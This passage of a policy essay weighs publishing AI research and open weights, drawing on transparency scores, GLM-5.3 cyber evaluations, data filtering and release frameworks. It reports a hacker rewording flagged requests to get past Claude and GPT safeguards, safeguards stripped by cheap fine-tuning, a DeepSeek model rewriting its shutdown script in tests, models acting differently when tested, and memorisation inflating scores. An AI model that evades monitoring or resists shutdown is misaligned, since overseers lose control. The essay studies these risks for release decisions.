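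They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They deliberately left out the benefits to science and the economy, which can make a paper worth publishing even if it harms security.

The balance has shifted somewhat since 2020, because a leading worry is now models that find flaws in software, which can be patched. But defenders can act on only some of what a paper contains. They can use an account of the kinds of flaw a model finds to decide where to look first, but a training recipe gives them nothing to fix. A developer that fears misuse therefore has more reason to withhold the recipe than the test results.

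Shevlane and Dafoe also don't accept that somebody else will soon publish the same thing as a reason to publish. They want researchers to ask what the whole field should do. This conflicts with the idea of marginal risk, which depends on what others have released or are about to release. The field-wide question seems right for deciding whether a piece of knowledge should become public at all, since otherwise every laboratory can justify publishing by saying that another one will. If the only question is when to publish, a competitor's likely publication date matters, as it does for weights.

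### Why developers have been publishing less

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test results and discussed safety, but withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI.

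The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It fell partly because the Index team had made several of the 100 indicators harder to satisfy. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek's score was for R1, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The whole industry can evidently learn a method from a paper that omits most of what the Index covers, including the data and the model's effects on society.

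Safety explains only some of this secrecy. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information such as a model's size and architecture, though knowing the size of a model that stays on someone else's machines gives little help to a person who wants to misuse it. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them. This makes it harder for others to prepare for those risks.

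The commercial reason is stronger, since ByteDance benefited from what DeepSeek published, but it doesn't apply equally to every company. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models, perhaps because business customers ask for this information. The paper suggests that the major companies, which ranked in the middle, want to avoid a very low place but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

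### If better methods drive most progress

The value of a secret method depends on how much of AI's progress comes from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability to about a sixth each year. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

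At a sixfold annual rate, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having √6, or about 2.4, times the computing power. A two-month lead, about as long as the DAPO team needed, is equivalent to 1.35 times. These figures are generous because they assume that a paper could convey the whole lead, including the part that consists of engineering skill and experience.

This strengthens Leahy's argument. A well-funded group can buy chips. If it lacks methods, a detailed paper may be more useful to it than an ageing set of weights, because it can reuse the method in every later model. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, secrecy favours the companies with the most chips over universities, because those companies can rediscover withheld methods and universities often can't. Together, these points are a reason to delay publishing the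 most valuable details of the training method, but hardly a reason to withhold safety results or a description of the data, since neither contains much algorithmic progress.

### What to publish, delay or share privately

A developer can publish most of the paper's contents as soon as it announces the model: the results with enough detail for others to repeat the tests, the total computing power used, a description of the data, and the main safety findings, including bad ones. If it publishes the weights, it also needs to describe the architecture. The law requires some disclosures in any case.

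The developer should use a list of contents written by someone else, to avoid choosing only flattering facts. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found that social media companies decided for themselves what to include in their transparency reports. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, they therefore propose a list based on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They also warn that disclosures can be wrong if outsiders can't check them.

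The best things to delay publishing are the details of a new training method and any failures that would reveal it. The developer should set a date in advance for publishing them. R1 suggests that secrecy lasts only a few months or so once the main idea is public, though an idea that nobody outside the developer has heard of could stay secret for longer.

Some details should go only to people who can act on them, such as software makers, government institutes and outside auditors. These details include the exact prompts that got past a safeguard, unpatched software flaws the model has found, and step-by-step results from tests of biological or chemical knowledge. An auditor may also need the full training record while it is still a commercial secret.

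Several signs would show that a developer is withholding too much:

- Other groups have already published a working version of the withheld method.
- Capable groups try to reproduce a headline result and fail, and can't tell whether the result or the description is at fault.
- No outsider has been able to check an important safety claim.
- The date for publication passes and the developer gives no new reason for waiting.
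- The withheld results are mostly unflattering ones.

Other signs would show that it is publishing too much:

- A group that could not previously build a model with some dangerous skill does so soon after publication, using the paper's method.
- Tricks from the safety evaluations turn up in real attacks.
- Defenders who read the paper say that they have no fix, or can't install one before attackers catch up.

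## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Weights are useful to far more people than a training recipe is, including criminals, and the developer can't take them back. Vonk (2026) often recommends running AI models on one's own computer, because nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. But in *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk describes the same permanence as a danger in the case of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking skills.

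### What people can do with weights

Through an API, a researcher can see a model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, the researcher can also record the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes an input, change some of them and see how the output changes. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, relies heavily on this access. Tse and colleagues note that some research on alignment, or getting models to do what people intend, also needs it.

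Published weights also let researchers train a model in ways its provider never offered. In early 2025, the DAPO team could test its changes to DeepSeek's training algorithm on Qwen2.5-32B because Alibaba had published the model's weights.

Researchers also needed weights to test methods for making models resist tampering, in which outsiders change a model to bring out behaviour its developer tried to prevent. A recent preprint found that no current approach withstands every attack, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in *MIT Technology Review*. Researchers could not have run the full range of attacks through an API, and developers need to know about these weaknesses before they rely on such a method.

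Published weights also let others repeat an experiment on the same model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular used the official GLM-5.3 weights for its tests in October 2026. Anyone who doubts the results can test the same weights. Repeating an experiment exactly also requires the same inference code and settings, including those that control randomness in the model's output.

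Finally, people can use weights without sending their data to another company. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face had to show closed models real attack commands to investigate, and the models' safeguards got in the way because the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which it said took hours instead of the usual days.

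A provider could have removed the obstacle by verifying Hugging Face's identity and relaxing the safeguards, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data outside the company. Published weights are also useful in places with poor internet connections and to groups that want to adapt a model to a language its developer neglected.

### What weights don't show about training

Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. People know this because Z.ai said so, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The weights contain the resulting skill but no record of the exercises, the rewards or the failed attempts. Researchers can measure the model's hacking ability, but they can't tell from the weights how much of it came from the practice. Tse and colleagues accept that nobody can reproduce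 a model's training from its weights without the data and training code.

The missing data also makes test results harder to interpret. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately planted in open-source programs. According to Pogorelec, a review of the transcripts found that code memorized in training had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. If the testers had had the training data, they could have picked programs that weren't in it. They can detect when the model reproduces memorized code using only the weights, but they can't compile a full list of what it was trained on.

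Publishing the weights can't settle disputes about a model's origins. Uren reports that in July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation from American models, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted this explained the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Someone with the weights could compare the two companies' models, but would find no record of where Moonshot's training examples came from.

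### How publication changes the risk

An API gives its provider several chances to stop misuse. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can shut down accounts, as *Media Monitor* notes. A provider can also look for patterns across many requests and correct a flaw for every user at once.

A developer that publishes weights loses these powers over every copy that other people run. It can't see who is using the model or for what, and Tse and colleagues add that it can't trace a particular case of misuse to its source. This admission is notable because Z.ai helped write their framework. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a better version, but the old copies will still work, and people who benefit from the flaw will keep them.

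The safeguards inside the model are also less secure, because further training can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The American standards institute NIST (2026) found in July that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hostile prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Some users weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened them.

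Even if very few people can remove a model's safeguards, one of them can share the altered copy with everybody else. Labels that mark text or images as AI-generated are just as easy to remove. A provider can add them to everything its API produces, but someone who runs the weights can leave them out.

However, monitoring an API can miss a lot of misuse. In June, Uren described a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to attack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests and continued. Uren concludes that nobody can separate criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's intent.

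The main advantage of an API may be that the provider can find out who its users are and cut them off later. A developer that keeps its weights private but sells access to anyone with a credit card gives up much of this advantage.

### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, after a two-week delay for safety work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September. Anthropic published its assessment on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), and Irregular's followed in October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI also tried the model on web browsers.

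The table's results for CAISI and GPT-6 Astra come from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), and Anthropic's figures come from Vonk.

| Assessor | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybersecurity tasks | Most capable open-weight model to date | About four months behind leading American models |
| Anthropic | Build a complete attack on a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
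| Anthropic | Take full control of what an open-source program does (100 tasks) | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0% |
| Irregular | Carry out an attack with many stages on a simulated network | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |
| Epoch AI | Break into a browser using security fixes that have not yet reached users | All 6 Firefox releases; no success with Chrome | None |

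CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 helps explain what a lag of four months means. It scored the best American and Chinese models on one scale of ability, where 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of its tasks would solve about 91% with that gain. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first had the same score. Barry estimated the lag at six to seven months, using a different index.

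Anthropic's V8 test can't show which of its two models is better. If the attempts were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3, so it could easily be chance. In the other test, Anthropic treated the rise from zero to 4% as crossing a threshold, but 4% of 100 tasks is only four.

GLM-5.3 is further behind in Z.ai's own figures. On ExploitBench, the benchmark Anthropic used for V8, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. These scores are so much higher than Anthropic's that they presumably count more than complete attacks. The comparison is also with a newer model. GLM-5.3 can be roughly level with Mythos Preview, the best closed model of April, and still trail its successor, Mythos 5, by a wide margin.

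Irregular based its scenarios on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. It did not refuse any of the tasks. In the three scenarios it completed, it worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts.

Memorization may have inflated some of the scores, since V8's code and past flaws are public, but it explains less well what GLM-5.3 did with whole browsers. An Anthropic researcher had it work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it.

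Each of Epoch's successful attacks cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days. Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000, though, and a criminal would need to do some of that preparation too. Epoch also spent about as much on Chrome without success.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its report favours its own products. Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Other evidence supports the finding about GLM-5.3, since Irregular met no refusals and Epoch AI triggered no safeguards at any provider it used, including Z.ai. The finding about Claude rests on Anthropic's own tests, and the hacker's use of Opus 4.5 is a reason for some caution, although that model is older.

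Anthropic's account of the model's hacking skill has better support. CAISI published its assessment first. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### The dispute over missing attacks

On 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". The model had reached the level of ability that made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview, but the disaster some people had predicted hadn't happened. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, for instance, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Lambert thought publishing Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden leap.

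The absence of known attacks is good evidence against a sudden, conspicuous collapse, because people would have noticed one even if they didn't know which model was responsible. It is weak evidence about ordinary crime, because an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware leaves no record with a provider, and victims can take months to discover a break-in. Researchers learned how the hacker who broke into the 14 companies worked only because they obtained the files from a machine he was using.

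A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none happened when the public is less likely to learn of the model's role. As an invented example, suppose someone thought in August that there was a 50% chance of criminals using GLM-5.3 in a serious attack by 6 October. If the public had a 20% chance of learning of the model's role in such an attack by then, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to 44%. If that chance were 90%, the estimate should fall to 9%.

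Later in October there was a wave of vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and then a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Neither settles the argument, because disclosures are not attacks and it is unclear in both cases which model, if any, the people involved had used. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the earlier post but was nervous about it. Lambert had said the world would be "more or less fine", but now doubted whether "fine" was the right word for the coming, expensive change in how the industry works with software. The harm so far had fallen mainly on companies that run large digital products.

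A developer making the same choice needs to know what waiting would have changed, but both sides have mostly argued about how much harm GLM-5.3 did in total. Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack, and TechNode reported on 5 November that Kimi's weights were public. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot had still released Kimi's on the same date, attackers would have waited about ten weeks. All six Firefox releases that Epoch AI broke into came out during those weeks, so the delay could have mattered. But Mozilla would also have needed someone to find the unpublished flaw in the meantime, perhaps through an API.

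### The argument about concentrated power

Some supporters of open weights care more about who controls AI than about research or hacking. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. When a handful of companies own the best models, they can decide who may use them, at what price and under which rules. Their power grows as governments and businesses depend more on those models. Public weights give everyone an alternative that no company can withdraw. Tse and colleagues add that public weights let more countries and organisations take part in developing and governing AI.

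The alternative has limits. In October the top eight models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard were all closed, and running the largest open-weight models takes hardware that few people have. Users also depend on the developer to publish the next model. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, said that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models", which suggests that the company's openness might not last. By July, according to Uren, the American and Chinese governments were both considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

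A customer who can switch to a model a few months old has a much better bargaining position than one with no alternative. Weights released after a delay give customers nearly as much bargaining power as weights released at once. This supports publishing strong models eventually more than it supports publishing a new model with dangerous skills on its first day. The exception is where a few months' lead is itself a source of power, as it may be in hacking.

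Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Lambert argues that open models help balance attackers and defenders, and Hugging Face's investigation is a good example. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours more caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. These interests are a reason to check the executives' factual claims, but don't make either argument wrong.

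### Options between an API and public weights

A developer can give some people most of the benefits of having the weights without publishing them. It can let researchers work with the weights on its own machines, or let approved users download them.

| What the user or developer needs | API | Weights on the developer's machines | Download for approved users | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
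| Look inside the model | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train it by any method | No | If the developer agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat an experiment after the developer retires the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep data private from the developer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer can watch and stop misuse | Yes | Yes | Mostly through contracts | No |

Keeping the weights on the developer's machines works well for interpretability research and outside safety checks. It works less well for an audit that might embarrass the developer, because the developer can watch the work and end it. This arrangement would not have helped Hugging Face keep its data private.

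Giving vetted organisations access to a model without letting them download the weights can help defenders considerably. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while the public had no access to the model. Hugging Face's trouble with safeguards came three months after that vetted-access programme began, so a developer that relies on vetting also needs to approve defenders before they face an emergency.

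Z.ai briefly used a similar arrangement. Before publishing the weights, it let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. It also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai can enforce this on its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can use those functions without verification unless the published version lacks them.

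Publishing the weights is the sensible default for a model no more dangerous than those people can already download, because withholding them mostly slows researchers down. Withholding them is worthwhile when the model has a dangerous skill that no downloadable model has and defenders can use the delay to fix something.

Approved downloads are the riskiest of the compromises, because a single leak has the same effect as publication. If each of ten approved groups has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 50 groups it is about 40%. A developer that plans to approve many groups should test the model as thoroughly as it would before publishing the weights.

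## Preparing and testing a model before its weights are published

A developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, so it has to do nearly all its safety work beforehand. Before training, it chooses what the model should not learn. After training, it tests how dangerous other people could make the model and compares the results with a limit it set before seeing them.

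### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A model trained to refuse questions about a dangerous pathogen may still have the answers in its weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring them out. With filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents from the data before training, so the model never learns what they contain. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available for open weights.

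Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, published in 2025. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first searched for telltale terms, then a classifier, a small model that sorts text, selected which of the suspicious documents to remove. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, about as much as 2,000 long books. That was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

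Safeguards added after training have a poor record of resisting tampering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the best of them withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in outside tests, although the developers of such methods often report resistance to thousands. Tse and colleagues cite attacks that needed only ten unrelated examples to recover knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned.

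Even 10,000 steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that attacks with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting enough suitable text might be harder, but nobody yet knows how much of a barrier that is.

The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when someone gave them a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine might find such a text itself, but it might also search badly, as people do in fields they don't know. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

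Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. This is hard to avoid when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which one in 1,000 is hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents but wrongly removes 2% of the others. It removes 950,000 hazardous documents and about 20 million harmless ones, so roughly 95% of what it removes is harmless. It also misses 50,000 hazardous documents. Larger models learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they need stricter filtering. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, so it makes sense to try the filter on a small model first.

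### Where filtering has worked and where it hasn't

The evidence so far suggests that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues report weaker results for very narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxic language. Even in biology the results conflict. OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The conflict is hard to explain because developers often don't say how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering, and they should include both figures in the paper.

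Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology knowledge because people who protect software need much of what attackers know. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to an October 2026 report by The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. Filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 points out of 57.5). The published model still matched a closed model from June in AISI's tests on simulated networks. Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

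The Arc Institute's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, and the model handled those viruses poorly as a result. Black and colleagues later found that further training on viral data could partly restore the ability. The exclusion protected against casual misuse, but much less against someone with the data and skill to retrain the model.

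Filtering is worth doing when a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, as it often can in parts of biology. The developer still has to test the finished model. Moonshot AI and OpenAI, for example, could not have known from filtering alone how much danger remained in their models.

### Why testing the model as shipped isn't enough

Developers usually test a model with its refusals intact, and often behind the filters of their own online service. Neither safeguard is secure once the weights are public, and fine-tuning can also teach the model new skills.

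Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), commissioned by DeepSeek, measured the effect of the filters alone in a test of whether the model would interfere with its own shutdown. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who tested only the online service, which has the safeguards, would have seen these attempts less than a third as often as someone who tested the model without them.

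In a worst-case test, the developer plays the attacker by fine-tuning a copy of its own model for harm, giving it useful tools and measuring what it can then do. Tse and colleagues regard such a test as necessary before publishing weights. They also want developers to consider it before training, because the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one without grows with model size. A developer choosing a size should estimate this gap as well as the performance it hopes for.

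### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran worst-case tests on it, which Eric Wallace and colleagues described in the 2025 paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which removed its refusals. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

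OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with o3, then one of its leading closed models. The modified model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

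*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one biology test, which covered practical know-how and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which already had public weights, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. When all the leading models score nearly as well as experts, a test may no longer distinguish them well, so a small difference in scores is weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous.

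People could already download DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models, so their similar scores are good evidence that gpt-oss added little. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because a level of ability that was acceptable in a closed model might not be acceptable in one with public weights.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly needed to know whether they would add to the risk from existing open-weight models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal and external tests and a worst-case fine-tuning study.

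The internal tests covered three subjects:

- knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings
- a broad range of misuse, including tasks in which the model used tools
- harmful requests in 17 languages, presented as text, images or audio and paired with harmless requests that looked similar

Without the harmless look-alikes, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The results on all three subjects were similar to those of other open-weight models.

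Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous hacking and weapons skills. Apollo Research checked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It did not think scores equal to other models' were enough to show this, so it also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make an existing dangerous capability easier to use. Other developers should ask the same question, because a model that takes spoken instructions can have the same hacking score as one that only an expert can operate.

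### What worst-case tests miss

If a team tries to make its own model dangerous and fails, a team with more time or a better idea might still succeed. Tse and colleagues therefore overstate what such attacks show when they say that they give a tighter upper limit on the harm a model could do. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic also acknowledged that month that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction.

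A negative result therefore means little unless the developer says how hard it tried to make the model dangerous. Failure means something different if the imagined attacker has $1,000 and a week than if it has $1 million and a year. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes that they record six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to medical researchers registering their plans before a trial.

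Most research on hostile changes to models has focused on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safety, such as merging two models, removing some of the weights, storing the weights at lower precision or distilling the model into another one. A safeguard that survives fine-tuning with one choice of data and settings may also fail with another. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which ones a developer can safely skip.

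Tse and colleagues point out that models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. They recommend repeating the affected tests after any important change to the training data, training method, architecture, tools or release plan. A developer that tested a model for its API and later decides to publish the weights can't rely on the old results alone.

### Two sets of rules for deciding

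To decide whether to publish the weights, a developer needs both test results and a limit to compare them against. The developer should set the limit before testing, because after spending months on a model it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing result. Two sets of rules from late 2026 do this differently.

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes it in detail. DeepSeek rates each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI. In each area, it compares the model with the best open-weight models and with a reference set of frontier models.

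| Tier | Ability in one area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without the service's filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

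For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after publication, and it has to consider releasing the model in stages. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* confirms that both L2 and L3 models need the committee's approval before their weights are published. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek rates a model's skills separately instead of using its overall rank, so a low average can't hide one dangerous skill. DeepSeek also approves online use and publication of the weights separately, so a model approved for online use may still not be approved for publication.

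For each risk, DeepSeek intends to record the likely severity, the probability, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions.

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November sorts releases into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have modified for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
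- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages, for example by giving vetted researchers access first.
- Red: the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again.

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore move from yellow to green without changing, for instance if software companies became faster at fixing flaws. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to limit the damage.

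Both sets of rules take their red lines from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They differ slightly over loss of control, which DeepSeek treats as one of its four main risks. Tse and colleagues keep a red line for it but leave it off their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open weights increase it.

### One invented model under both sets of rules

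Suppose a developer measures hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100. The best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model 80. The developer's new model scores 70 without the service's filters and 78 after hostile fine-tuning. Experts have decided that public weights enter the yellow zone at 50 and the red zone at 85. (All the numbers are invented, and Tse and colleagues would use a broader judgement than a single score.)

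The first row below gives the result for this model. Each later row changes one thing about the example.

| Situation | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | L2: extra conditions | Yellow: restricted or staged release |
| Fine-tuning raises the score to 87 | L2: extra conditions | Red: no release for now |
| A competitor publishes weights that score 75 | L1: ordinary release | Yellow: restricted or staged release |
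| The new model scores 82, or 84 after fine-tuning | L3: needs a documented margin | Yellow: restricted or staged release |
| The best existing models score 30, and the new one scores 35 even after fine-tuning | L3: needs a documented margin | Green: full release |

In the original example, both sets of rules require extra work but do not forbid publication. In the second row, the outcome depends on what counts as a worst-case test. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe testing the model without the service's filters, which is a less demanding test than fine-tuning the model for harm. DeepSeek might still stop the release during its red-line analysis, but only if that analysis covers what fine-tuning could do.

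The third row is the most worrying because a competitor's release has moved an unchanged model from L2 to L1, where it no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. Small increases in risk could accumulate this way. The zones make this less likely because the red line stays in place, although Tse and colleagues also allow lighter checks for models that add little to what is already available.

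DeepSeek's comparison is practical, though, because a company can measure whether its model beats another much more easily than it can decide how much hacking ability society can withstand. The comparison can also be too strict, as in the last row, where a harmless model gets the highest tier because all its rivals are even weaker. The red-line analysis should clear such a model quickly.

A developer could use both methods, comparing the model with others to decide how thoroughly to test it and using a fixed red line to decide whether to publish. For this to work, even L1 models would need a brief check against the red line.

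### Weak points in the tests

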